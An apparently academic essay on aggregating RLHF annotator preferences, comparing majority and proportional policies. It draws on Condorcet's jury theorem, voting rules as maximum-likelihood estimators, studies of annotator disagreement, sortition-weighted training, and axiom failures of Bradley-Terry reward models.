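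### Annotators as fallible judges

When a question has a correct answer, the classic argument for following the majority is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its conditions:

- There are two options, and one of them is correct however people vote.
- Every voter has the same chance p of choosing it, and p is above one half.
- Whether one voter is right makes no difference to the chance that another is.

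Under these conditions, a larger group is more likely to reach the correct majority, and the chance approaches certainty as the group grows. For an odd number n of voters, Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, gives the formula

P(majority is right) = sum over h from (n + 1)/2 to n of [ n! / (h! (n − h)!) ] · p^h · (1 − p)^(n − h)

If each annotator is independently right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 annotators is right about 98% of the time. A proportional policy is right only 60% of the time on average, however many annotators the developer recruits, because it reproduces their mistakes at the same rate. Developers often use small panels, where the majority's advantage is much smaller. A majority is right 65% of the time with three annotators and 68% with five.

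The same assumptions give the odds that the majority is right for a particular split. Each vote multiplies the odds in favour of its option by p/(1 − p), which is 1.5 when p is 0.6. If 100 annotators split 60–40, 40 votes on each side cancel out. If the two answers seemed equally likely beforehand, the remaining 20 votes put the odds that the majority is right at 1.5^20, or about 3,300 to 1. A dose with 40% support therefore has about a 1 in 3,300 chance of being correct, not a 40% chance, and a model that recommends it in 40% of answers is almost certainly wrong in those answers.

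Independence is the condition that fails most often. According to the encyclopedia entry, a secret ballot does not guarantee it, since voters share evidence, concepts and working conditions. Annotators may all check the same misleading web page. Suppose each is right 70% of the time on four fifths of the questions, but only 20% of the time on the rest, where the obvious source is wrong. Their average is still 60%, but a majority of 101 is now right on only about 80% of questions, and hiring more annotators will not help. On the misleading questions, the majority is nearly always wrong and a proportional policy is right 20% of the time, but the majority policy is still much better overall.

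### Voting rules as estimates

With more than two responses, "follow the majority" is ambiguous even when one response is correct. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, contrast two views of voting. In the first, voters want different things and voting is a way to reach a compromise. In the second, some options are objectively better, and each ballot is a noisy estimate of which ones.

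The second view treats voting as statistical estimation. A *noise model* specifies how likely each ballot is for any given truth, and the *maximum-likelihood estimate* is the answer that makes the actual ballots most probable. Condorcet assumed that a voter orders any two candidates correctly with the same probability, above one half. He solved the problem for two and three candidates, and Peyton Young solved it for any number two centuries later. The best estimate is the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise preferences, a rule John Kemeny had already proposed. In the car-free example, the ranking B, C, A agrees with 175 of the 300 pairwise preferences (55 + 55 + 65), more than any other. If the three responses had a true order and annotators erred as Condorcet assumed, the best estimate of that order would put B first.

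Other kinds of error lead to other winners. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that every rule that awards points for each position on a ballot gives the best estimate of the truly best response under some noise model. If voters are twice as likely to submit a ranking that puts the truly best response first as any other ranking, the best estimate is the plurality winner, A. If the probability of a ranking doubles with each place higher it puts that response, the best estimate is the Borda winner, B.

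Ranked-choice voting, which selects C, is never the best method for estimating a single correct winner if voters' errors are independent and follow the same distribution. Under those assumptions, if two sets of ballots each give the same best estimate of the winner, the combined ballots must give it too. Ranked-choice voting can violate this requirement. A developer therefore needs to know what kinds of errors annotators make as well as how often they make them.

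The choice of voting rule does not settle whether annotators disagree because some are mistaken or because their preferences conflict. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) cites a theorem that a rule maximises voters' total utility, for some way of assigning utilities, exactly when it is a maximum-likelihood estimator for some noise model. The points in a Borda count, for instance, can stand for how much a voter values each response or for how strongly the ballot indicates that the response is best.

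If annotators have different values, there is no hidden ranking to estimate. Micha (2025) argues in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that, in that case, developers should judge an aggregation method by whether it meets basic requirements of fairness and consensus. When the reward has to be a weighted sum of a response's features, standard Bradley-Terry fitting can fail even a very mild requirement by ranking one response below another when every annotator prefers the first.

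### Three roles for annotators

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the right way to combine judgements depends on why the developer is asking for them. Annotators may extend the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold authority, meaning their decision gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer disagrees with it.

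Coyne compares two ways of recording a 60–40 split. A majority label keeps only the winner, while a graded label keeps the 60%.

| Role | What an annotator's choice represents | Suitable label |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | What the designers would probably choose | Usually majority |
| Evidence about a fact | A judgement that can be right or wrong | Usually majority |
| Evidence about community opinion | One member's view, or a judgement of what others think | Graded |
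| Authority | A decision on behalf of the public | Left open |

Coyne's clearest example of the first role is OpenAI's work on its 2022 model InstructGPT. OpenAI wrote that it was aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". It tested applicants for the annotation work on how often they agreed with the researchers, with 75% as a soft threshold, and answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. When these annotators disagreed, the researchers could look at the case and decide, so nobody had to choose between majority and proportional aggregation.

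Coyne puts Anthropic's early work, also from 2022, in the evidence category. Anthropic let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, did not filter annotators by agreement, and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. This classification is less secure because Anthropic described its aim as testing training techniques, and its annotators could have been supplying evidence about what is harmful or about what people like them consider harmful. On Coyne's account, the first kind of evidence calls for majority labels and the second for graded labels.

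A graded label determines only what the reward model learns, so the language model does not have to sample its answers in proportion to community opinion, even though evidence about that opinion seems to favour a proportional policy. It can instead state in every answer what percentage of the community holds each view.

Coyne leaves the aggregation rule open when annotators have authority, because the choice then depends on what is fair and legitimate. He takes majority rule as a starting point, especially when those who lose on one issue can win on another, so Saunders's point about minorities that always lose applies here too. So calling annotators representatives of the public doesn't determine whether aggregation should be majority or proportional.

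Removing annotators who disagree with the designers makes sense if the annotators are meant to extend the designers' judgement, but defeats the purpose if they are meant to show what the public thinks. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) warns that a team can raise its agreement scores by removing dissenting annotators or labels, and then mistake the result for better data.

### What studies of disagreement have found

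In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined why annotators disagree in two datasets that consist mainly of real user requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four annotators, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, each judged by three to five. After setting aside cases in which every annotator had only a slight preference or none, they found opposing preferences in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of the pairs with opposing preferences and recorded the likely causes.

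| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt has more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
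| Factual or other errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because one disagreement can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of disagreements involve individual taste or an underspecified prompt, which is good evidence against treating all disagreement as noise. But the percentages are rough, because the researchers inferred the causes from the text instead of asking the annotators, and checked their agreement with one another on only 50 examples from each dataset.

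Most of these disagreements also differ from the one over car-free streets. If one person wants a 50-word answer about whether to give a gold or silver necklace and another wants 350 words, the model can learn each user's preference, whereas a random length would suit neither. When a prompt has two reasonable readings, the annotators may not disagree, and the model could ask what the user meant. The jury theorem applies most directly to the 14% and 24% that involve errors.

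Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one response about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even after training on every individual label. They also trained models to predict a range of judgements for each response. These models were better at identifying cases where annotators disagreed, scoring 0.16 higher on a standard measure of accuracy (on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Such a model can flag a disagreement for review, but it cannot determine whether the cause is a mistake or a difference in values.

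In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to infer the cause of disagreement from each annotator's pattern of choices. They distinguished three causes. Mistakes in carrying out the task call for better training, unclear policies call for rewriting, and differences in values call for a decision about whose views count. They used DICES, a Google safety dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations. They fitted simple rules to predict each person's "unsafe" ratings from features of the conversation, then compared these with rules fitted to experts' ratings.

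Some annotators called a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although their task was to judge only the model's reply. Oesterling and colleagues count this as a mistake. Others objected when the model changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark, a case the policy did not clearly address. Age groups also differed over a conversation in which the user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the model replied kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennial annotators tended to call this unsafe, while older ones were more likely to accept it.

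The method recovered the difference between two simulated annotators, one instructed to treat weapons as safe and the other to treat drugs as safe. With real people, the same pattern of disagreement can have more than one explanation. Someone who thinks a friendly reply to a hateful user is harmful could give much the same annotations as someone who misread the instructions. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that unclear policy and conflicting values are often hard to separate, because clarifying a policy usually means choosing between values.

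Annotators can also disagree because they have no settled view. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM in which someone had rated an identical response to an identical prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They judged that in 57% of these cases the content gave people no basis for a preference. One person, for example, scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. In another 32%, people seemed to be forming a view on the spot. One scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. These percentages cover only a small set of inconsistent ratings, so they do not show how common such ratings are overall.

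Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding ratings that don't reflect a preference, and asking better questions when people are forming views on the spot. Neither the majority nor the proportional policy can do this. When annotators choose almost at random, the majority choice is also close to random, and a proportional policy reproduces their choices as though they were opinions.

### Harmful requests

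In most disagreements about taste, people can each have the answer they want. Harmful requests are different, because some annotators approve of a response that others think nobody should receive.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The raters disagreed most about prompts that the researchers had designed to be moderately to highly harmful, but not extreme. One of these prompts asked which tools or objects academic literature most often records in self-harm incidents. A clinician might need this information, but a person in crisis might misuse it.

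Features of the prompts, such as a link to child harm or crime, explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' own traits explained 2%, or 7% when the analysis allowed traits to interact. People who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher ratings on average, while more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower ones. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement is structured and not just noise. The results support that view, although the measured traits explain little of the disagreement.

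Ghafouri and colleagues analysed the same ratings and found that when one person rated two prompts with the same meaning, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts, generally towards calling them harmful, because inconsistent raters tended to give lower scores.

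That result does not show that the filtered verdicts are better. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may remove people partly for being permissive. If so, a step meant to remove noise also reduces the weight of one side in a conflict of values.

Proportional sampling works badly for dangerous requests, even if every rating reflects a firm view. Suppose 30 of 100 annotators would let the model explain how to make a dangerous substance, and 70 would have it refuse. Under a proportional policy, the model explains it 30% of the time, so someone who asks ten times has a 97% chance of getting the instructions. The 70 wanted nobody to have them, but anyone persistent can get them. A majority policy also does not protect a minority who foresee a danger that most people have missed.

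Zhang and colleagues describe a stricter option, refusing whenever any user thinks the model should. With many annotators, this would block almost everything. If each of 100 people independently objects to a harmless request 2% of the time, at least one of them objects 87% of the time. Oesterling and colleagues propose adding the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to those of the majority, so the model treats a response as unsafe if any group's rules flag it. This protects groups that see harm where others do not. But adding rules can only increase the number of responses treated as unsafe, so it doesn't help groups harmed by refusals, such as teenagers whose questions about sex go unanswered.

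These disagreements usually involve facts as well as values. How much a response would help someone cause harm is a factual question that specialists may answer far better than a random annotator. How much risk to accept so that clinicians and researchers can get information is a value judgment. A developer could let specialists estimate the risk and a broader panel set the acceptable level, then apply that limit in every conversation. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to report what such limits exclude, who sets them, and whether they suppress some populations more than others.

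### Sorting questions before choosing a rule

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions, each with its own annotators, instructions and way of combining answers. He would treat the accuracy of a medical dose as a question of fact, and the offensiveness of words in popular songs as a question of community opinion. Designers could choose the model's tone, while a representative panel would decide politically controversial questions.

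Whole prompts are hard to sort this way because one prompt often raises several kinds of question. A prompt about expanding a city's car-free streets raises the factual question of whether ambulances could still reach every house, but also the question of how to weigh cleaner air against easier access by car, which is a matter of preference. Suppose 15 of the 35 annotators who favour C do so only because they wrongly believe that ambulances would be shut out, and would otherwise choose B. Correcting the mistake changes the proportional policy from 45% A, 20% B and 35% C to 45% A, 35% B and 20% C, while the majority policy answers B in either case.

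Questions that look factual can also have more than one good answer. *Hidden Consensus* gives the example of the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also included Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963. If 60% of annotators chose 1957 and 40% chose 1963, applying the jury theorem would mean treating the 40% as mistaken, even though a good answer would explain both dates.

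Whoever decides whether a dispute is factual or a conflict of values has considerable power. Classifying it as factual means treating the minority's view as an error, while a mistaken view can gain protection if the dispute is classified as a conflict of values. Annotators could vote on the classification, but the majority would gain from calling the question factual, because the model would then give their answer every time, and the minority would gain from calling it a matter of values. If the designers decide, their judgement affects every later step, even if the annotators formally have authority over the answers.

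One of Coyne's examples shows that the line between error and conflict of preferences can be contestable. He lets a representative panel decide whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. He accepts that the question has a factual answer, but argues that refusing to give it raises questions of democratic legitimacy. Critics could reply that a panel's vote is a poor reason to withhold a well-established fact from someone who asks for it. The panel has a stronger claim to decide whether the model should bring up the subject unprompted.

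To help distinguish error from a conflict of values, a developer could give annotators the relevant facts and ask again. If they then agree, much of the original disagreement was probably error. If they still disagree, and repeat their choices after a delay, a conflict of values becomes more likely, though people can also hold on to a factual mistake. The rate of disagreement alone is weak evidence. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from early work at OpenAI and Anthropic to support the view that human preferences are diverse. But OpenAI had asked its annotators to apply the researchers' preferences, so some of their disagreement may have come from applying them badly.

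When it is unclear whether a disagreement is an error or a conflict of preferences, choosing the wrong policy has different consequences in each case. Suppose 100 annotators split 60–40. If the question is factual and the jury theorem's conditions hold, a proportional policy gives wrong answers about 40% of the time. If the disagreement is a conflict of preferences, a majority policy never gives 40 of the annotators the answer they prefer. For questions about doses or electrical wiring, the danger of wrong answers is a strong reason to follow the majority until better evidence is available. On a political question, a reply can set out both positions and the evidence for each, which avoids guessing which kind of disagreement it is.

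## How annotating differs from voting

When annotators want different things, the arguments for proportional and majority aggregation both borrow from democratic theory. Saunders wrote about citizens who deserve equal chances of deciding, and May about voters choosing between two options. Annotators are paid to compare texts, and Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, list several ways their task differs from an election. Some of these differences cause problems for a proportional policy, some for a majority policy, and a few for both.

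### A labour pool in place of an electorate

Citizens vote because the law gives them the right to, whereas annotators have a say because a firm hired them, and they keep it by following the client's instructions. If those instructions ask them only to extend the developer's own judgement, one of the roles Coyne describes, they are not acting as voters. If they do give their own views, a 45% share is a share of the people who took the job, not of the public.

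Annotators also don't have equal influence. People who work longer supply more comparisons, and ordinary training gives each comparison equal weight. If A's 45 supporters on the car-free question each label twice as much as everyone else, they count as 90 people out of 145, and a policy proportional to the data answers A 62% of the time instead of 45%. The majority policy does worse, because A now beats both rivals by 90 to 55 and the policy switches from always answering B to always answering A, which 55 of the 100 annotators rank last.

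Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that standard training has this property. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, that every question is a choice between two responses, and that training and use involve the same mix of questions. The trained model then has exactly the same effect on everyone's average welfare as a model that picks a random annotator for each question and copies that person's choice. Annotators who label a question more often are more likely to be picked. (The result applies to a model that answers at the rates its scores imply, which corresponds to β = 1 and an even reference model.) Whoever recruits the annotators therefore determines, intentionally or not, how much each person's preferences count.

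The obvious remedy is to make the annotator pool resemble the public. Citizens' assemblies do this by *sortition*, a lottery with demographic quotas. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) applied sortition to the PRISM dataset. They drew a panel of 145 from 1,394 raters, which was the largest panel that could meet quotas matching US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age.

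They then trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters by direct preference optimisation. One version learned from everyone's comparisons, one from the panel's alone, and one from everyone's with each rater weighted by their chance of being drawn. A fourth version used 230 raters marked in PRISM as representative of the US. They tested the models on 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers to each question five times.

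| Comparison between 8-billion-parameter models | How often the first ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Panel only, against all raters | 61.8% |
| Panel only, against PRISM's US sample | 57.6% |
| All raters weighted, against all raters unweighted | 52.0% |

The panel's advantage is substantial, but representativeness probably doesn't explain all of it. Sana and colleagues prove that training with the weights has the same objective as training on a panel, averaged over all the panels the lottery might draw. Weighting should therefore help about as much as a panel, but it hardly helped. They trained on only one panel, which may have been a lucky draw. They also gave every model the same number of training steps, so the panel's 5,737 comparisons each came up about 20 times and the full set's 57,750 only twice. Shortening the panel model's training narrowed its lead slightly and left the ranking unchanged,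 so repetition is probably not the main explanation.

Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the US. A rater in Leeds could fill a quota meant for someone in Ohio, whatever their views on American politics. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that quotas are imperfect proxies for values and that demographic balance falls short of democratic legitimacy. The study also changed whose ratings counted but kept the aggregation method fixed, so it gives no reason to prefer either proportional or majority aggregation.

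A skewed annotator pool affects proportional and majority policies differently. Suppose a city's residents hold the same three rankings as the annotators, but 30% favour A, 25% B and 45% C. A proportional policy fitted to the annotators gives A 15 points too often and C 10 points too rarely. The majority policy still correctly picks B, because residents prefer B to A by 70 to 30 and to C by 55 to 45. But if C's support among residents were 55%, the majority policy would be wrong every time.

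### A ballot that comes from the model

Voters choose from a short list of candidates, but a language model can produce unlimited responses. Annotators compare only a few responses, which usually come from the model itself.

This is a basic problem for a proportional policy, because a first-choice share has a clear meaning only when everyone chooses from the same list. If 100 annotators could choose any possible text, they might have 100 different favourites, each with a share of 1%. To get shares of 45%, 20% and 35%, somebody has to sort the texts into positions first, which raises the same difficulty as clones.

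The majority policy has a milder version of the problem. B is the Condorcet winner among three responses, but someone could still write a fourth that beats it, as the answer about consulting residents did. Choosing a response under this policy means only that no response tried so far does better. If someone writes a better one, the developer can adopt it without anyone having to decide how many positions there are.

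Conitzer and colleagues point out that annotators could write their own preferred response. This works like a write-in vote and would reveal views that the model never expresses, but it takes far more of an annotator's time than choosing between two texts.

Because new responses keep appearing, a developer needs a score for every response, including those nobody has seen. Dai and Fleisig conclude that some standard requirements for voting rules, such as electing any option that a majority ranks first, have no clear counterpart in annotation. They restate others, including Condorcet consistency, which in their version requires one response to outscore another when the population's *average* preference for it, measured in reward, exceeds a set margin.

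A developer could satisfy the restated axiom while overruling the majority. Suppose 60 people each gain 1 unit of reward from B rather than C, and 40 people each gain 2 units from C rather than B. The majority prefers B, but C has the higher average reward, because the people who prefer it gain 80 units in total and those who prefer B gain 60. The restated axiom would therefore put C first.

### Scores for responses nobody has compared

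An election counts only the votes people cast on the question being decided, so officials don't infer a town's vote on parking from its vote on schools. A reward model constantly has to make similar inferences because each annotator sees few prompts. Halpern and colleagues write that it must generalize to new responses, to new prompts, and from the annotators to the model's users.

Micha, Luise Ge and five co-authors prove that the extension can reverse even a unanimous preference. They assume that a reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, and that each annotator ranks responses by a weighted sum of their own. The developer chooses one weight per feature, so they cannot adjust one response's score independently.

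Here is their construction with invented labels. Two thirds of annotators want answers that are clear and favor expanding car-free streets, and they value both qualities equally. The other third do not care about clarity and want answers that favor less expansion.

| Response | Expansion | Clarity | Value to two thirds | Value to one third | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | about 0.9 |
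| Q | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | about 0.5 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R′ | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | just below 0 |

The two groups rank P, Q and R in opposite orders. The Bradley-Terry fit wants evenly spaced scores for these three responses, and the expansion feature alone supplies them, so clarity gets almost no weight. R′ proposes slightly less expansion than R and is a little clearer. Everyone prefers it, the larger group for its clarity and the smaller group for its restraint. The fitted reward responds almost entirely to expansion and ranks it below R. (In the full construction, P and Q have near-copies too, which keeps the fit balanced.)

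The theorem covers Bradley-Terry fitting and other methods that minimise one of the usual convex losses. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* notes that the published proof uses a wrong value for the weights, but that the proof gives the same result once the value is corrected.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that the failure persists with two more flexible kinds of reward model. These are polynomials of any fixed degree and, given suitable limits on their parameters, neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more. Whatever degree or width the developer chooses, the failure occurs for some set of responses.

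Hollender and Kraiczy attribute the failure to the way training handles disagreement. When people disagree about a comparison, training penalizes a large gap in scores whichever way it points, which limits the overall size of the weights. Within that limit, training favors differences that are large or come up often, so a small difference that everyone agrees about, like the clarity of R′, may get too little weight. The two also prove that linear rewards respect unanimity again, under suitable assumptions, if the differences between compared responses are equal in length and spread evenly over all directions. Even then, the rewards can contradict majorities.

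The theorems establish that bad cases exist, not that they are common. A hundred people rarely agree on anything contested, and many developers retrain the features along with the weights, which the linear theorem does not cover. But the failures also occur in real data. *Axiom Satisfiability* tested, on real data with several annotators' labels, a method designed to reduce them. The method produced 16.12% fewer violations of unanimous and majority preferences than a linear Bradley-Terry fit, so most of the violations remained.

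Majority rule can also override a unanimous preference when the reward must be a weighted sum of features. Micha and co-authors prove this for any method that uses only the winner of each pairwise vote. Their fix builds a ranking from the top down. At each position, it tries the responses with the most pairwise wins first and skips any placement that no weighted sum of the features could produce or that would contradict a unanimous preference.

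A proportional policy requires more accurate predictions on new prompts than a majority policy does, because it must reproduce each answer's share of support. If a model overestimates C's support on a new question by ten percentage points, users get C ten points too often. A majority policy would still choose correctly between B and A as long as the estimate of B's 55% support was off by less than five points.

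### What dishonest annotators could gain

Voters often know enough about an election to vote tactically. Conitzer and colleagues give an example of how an annotator might do the same when rating responses from 0 to 10. Two people rate a response 6, and a third thinks it deserves 3. If the third person rates it honestly, the average is 5. If they give it 0, the average falls to 4, which is closer to their honest rating. If the developer uses the median, the result is 6 either way.

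A paid annotator has little reason to answer strategically. They may never use the finished model, and they seldom know how the developer will combine the answers. Dai and Fleisig consider strategic voting less of a concern when there are so many possible responses. They cite a result on simple classifiers in which about 10% of the people supplying data had to coordinate to change the outcome substantially. They suggest that poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases may be more common problems.

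Quality control could create such a bad incentive. If annotators keep their jobs by agreeing with reviewers, some will choose what they expect a reviewer to choose. Suppose 10 of C's 35 supporters answer as B's supporters do. A proportional policy then gives C 25% of the time instead of 35%, while the majority policy still answers B.

Organised manipulation is a more serious threat where a developer collects feedback from the public online, because a company or campaign could open many accounts. A voting rule is *false-name-proof* if nobody can gain by doing this, and neither target has this property. Ten fake accounts that favour C would raise its proportional share from 35% to 41%. Those ten would not change the majority policy, but with 31 fake accounts C would beat B by 66 to 65, and the policy would give C every time.

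Kim and colleagues prove a limit on what a group can gain by lying about its rankings under their own policy, which gives each response a probability in proportion to its worst pairwise result. A group that favours a response already supports it in every comparison, so lying cannot improve that response's result. The group can only drag its rivals down, and each rival keeps the votes of the people who honestly rank it first. If the group makes up a share w of the population and its favourite's worst result is u, then after any lie

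probability of the favourite ≤ u / (u + 1 − w) ≤ (1 + w) / 2

For C's 35 supporters, w and u are both 0.35, so the first limit is 35%. C's probability is 26% if they rank honestly. If all 35 pretend to rank B last, B's worst result falls from 55% to 20%, and C's probability rises to the 35% limit. The lie also raises the probability of A, the answer they like least, from 33% to 45%. If A is worth 0 to them and C is worth 1, the lie benefits only those who value B below about 0.44. Under the maximal lottery, the same lie raised C's probability from 0% to 60%.

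Kim and colleagues also used their film rankings to calculate how much a group could raise the probability of its favourite film by misreporting its preferences.

| Method | Average gain in probability |
|---|---|
| Standard training with a reward model | 0.061 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 0.012 |
| Their policy, sharpening parameter 1 | under 0.001 |

(The paper calls the sharpening parameter β, but it controls how strongly the policy favours responses whose worst results are good, not the penalty for leaving the reference model.) The advantage held for β settings up to 10. These figures come from calculated lies, not observed ones, and are averages over groups that make up 5% of the population on average. The Nash method's average of 0.012 therefore does not rule out a case like the car-free one. Kim and colleagues also point out that their bound limits how over-represented a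 group can become but does not remove an individual's reason to lie.

A stronger result holds for questions with two possible responses. Under the assumptions of Wojtowicz and colleagues, no annotator gains by lying when a developer decides each question by a separate vote, provided that extra support never hurts a response. Majority voting and random dictatorship both meet this condition, so wanting honest answers gives a developer no reason to prefer either one here. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite separate work by Thomas Kleine Buening and others on annotators who manipulate the comparisons from which a developer estimates preferences.

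### No next election

Voters who lose an election can campaign, find allies and vote the government out. Annotators usually do not learn which side won, and they cannot remove the developer, who alone decides whether to ask again.

This undercuts part of the standard defence of majority rule. Majorities among annotators may still shift from question to question, but outvoted annotators can't act to change the result, as voters can. Suppose that in a group of 100, 35 people care intensely about one proposal, a different 35 care intensely about a second, and everyone else mildly opposes each. Both proposals fail by 65 to 35. In a council, the two groups could agree to support each other's proposals, and both would pass by 70 to 30. Annotators judge one prompt at a time and never meet, so a majority policy gives the opponents' answer to both questions.

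A proportional policy would give each proposal's supporters 35% of the answers. That share reflects how many supporters there are but not how much they care, and the two groups still could not make a deal. The lack of a deal is not always a loss, because a deal would leave the other 30 people with two proposals they dislike.

Dai and Fleisig cite the political theorist David Miller, who argued in 1992 that the Borda count often works well but that key decisions about values might require majority rule. Miller was writing about deliberative democracy, in which citizens discuss a question before they vote on it. A developer who applies his conclusion to annotation needs another reason to think a majority of annotators has authority.

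### Users who leave and people who never take part

A law binds the people who voted against it. A user who dislikes an answer can ask again or try another model.

Under the proportional policy, the model gives C 35% of the time, so someone who wants C and asks three times has a 73% chance of getting it. The share of answers people end up using may therefore differ from the share the model produces. Under the majority policy, the model gives B every time, so a dissatisfied user has to change models. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group that cannot agree on a restaurant and splits up. People poorly served by one AI system might likewise pool their resources and build another.

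A minority has a weaker complaint against a majority policy if its members can switch to a model that suits them better, but switching helps little if every developer follows the same majority. Conitzer and colleagues add that separate systems can divide people unnecessarily, that a national government may need a single system for everyone, and that AI systems with competing goals might come into conflict.

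Some of the people a model affects are neither users nor annotators. If a resident uses a model to draft a proposal to close a street and the council adopts it, a shopkeeper on that street may lose customers without ever having used the model. Conitzer and colleagues would start from the *stakeholder population*, meaning everyone the system affects, with representatives for those who cannot easily state their preferences, such as small children and animals. Dai and Fleisig draw a related distinction between preferences that a developer can personalise and judgements that must apply to all users.

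Neither target includes the shopkeeper. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe protecting individuals by setting a floor below which nobody's welfare may fall. They tested this on the preferences of 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset. Without a floor, standard training, random dictatorship and maximizing average welfare each left some annotators worse off than if the model had chosen between the two responses at random. With a floor, nobody fell below it, but average welfare was lower. But a developer can set such a floor only for people whose preferences it has measured.

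### What carries over from social choice

Conitzer and colleagues reply that social choice theory should still guide the design. A developer who trains on conflicting feedback is already combining preferences, and one who ignores the theory is likely to repeat known mistakes. They suggest adding an explicit step in which several people rank the same responses, a chosen voting rule combines the rankings, and the combined ranking is used to train the reward model.

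This reply does not depend on annotators being voters. Conitzer and colleagues consider giving experienced evaluators extra weight, which a public election would forbid, and treating ethical principles as the "voters". They ask developers to check which social choice concepts matter for their purpose instead of adopting all of them. They leave open whether democratic norms apply to AI development.

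Dai and Fleisig argue that the differences between annotating and voting prevent well-known theorems from applying immediately. Abhilash Mishra's *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) does apply two of them directly. Kenneth Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. If such a rule respects unanimity and ranks each pair of options using only people's preferences between those two, it must be a dictatorship. Amartya Sen's theorem shows that no rule can accept every set of preferences, respect unanimity and also let two or more people each decide some matter of their own.

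Arrow's and Sen's theorems both apply to annotators, since their proofs do not depend on who supplies the rankings, but they rule out less than they seem to. A reward model avoids Arrow's conclusion if its ranking of two responses can depend on other responses, as it already does under Bradley-Terry fitting. Sen's conclusion is harder to avoid, even with personalised answers, because people may care what a model tells others.

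| Result | What it needs from annotation |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry fitting follows the Borda ranking | A fixed set of responses, each with a freely adjustable score |
| A maximal lottery always exists | A fixed set of responses and the share preferring each in every pair |
| Random dictatorship rewards honesty | One favourite per person from a fixed list, with weights set in advance |
| Pairwise shares do not determine first-choice shares | Three or more responses |

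These requirements concern data, and a developer can often meet them. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, under their assumptions about utilities and questions, one model with fixed parameters can give each person the same average welfare as random dictatorship would, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes.

The arguments for legitimacy depend on who is asked and whether the developer is bound by their answers. Giving people equal chances, as Saunders proposes, is fair to those who have a claim to decide, but firms do not hire annotators on that basis. May's conditions require equal treatment of all voters, but do not cover people who were never asked. Choosing a panel by lot (sortition) could supply a better sample, but the panel would only be a source of training data unless the developer committed to following its decisions.

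Both targets can still be justified by more modest claims. A majority policy can estimate the answer most users would prefer to any other, and a proportional policy can estimate how opinion is divided. Each estimate is accurate only if the annotators resemble the people whose opinions it describes, and a developer can test it by asking a new sample of those people to judge the same responses.

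## Which target serves people better

Suppose 100 people ask a model the same question, and each gains one unit of benefit from getting the response they prefer. Sixty prefer one response and 40 prefer another. A majority policy produces a total benefit of 60. A proportional policy produces 52 on average, because 60% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one get the response they prefer (36 + 16).

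The comparison reverses if the smaller group cares much more. If each of the 40 gains five units instead of one, the majority policy still produces 60 units, but the proportional policy produces 36 + 80 = 116.

| Policy | Total if everyone gains 1 | Total if the 40 gain 5 each |
|---|---|---|
| Always the majority's response | 60 | 60 |
| Proportional | 52 | 116 |
| Coin toss | 50 | 130 |
| Always the minority's response | 40 | 200 |

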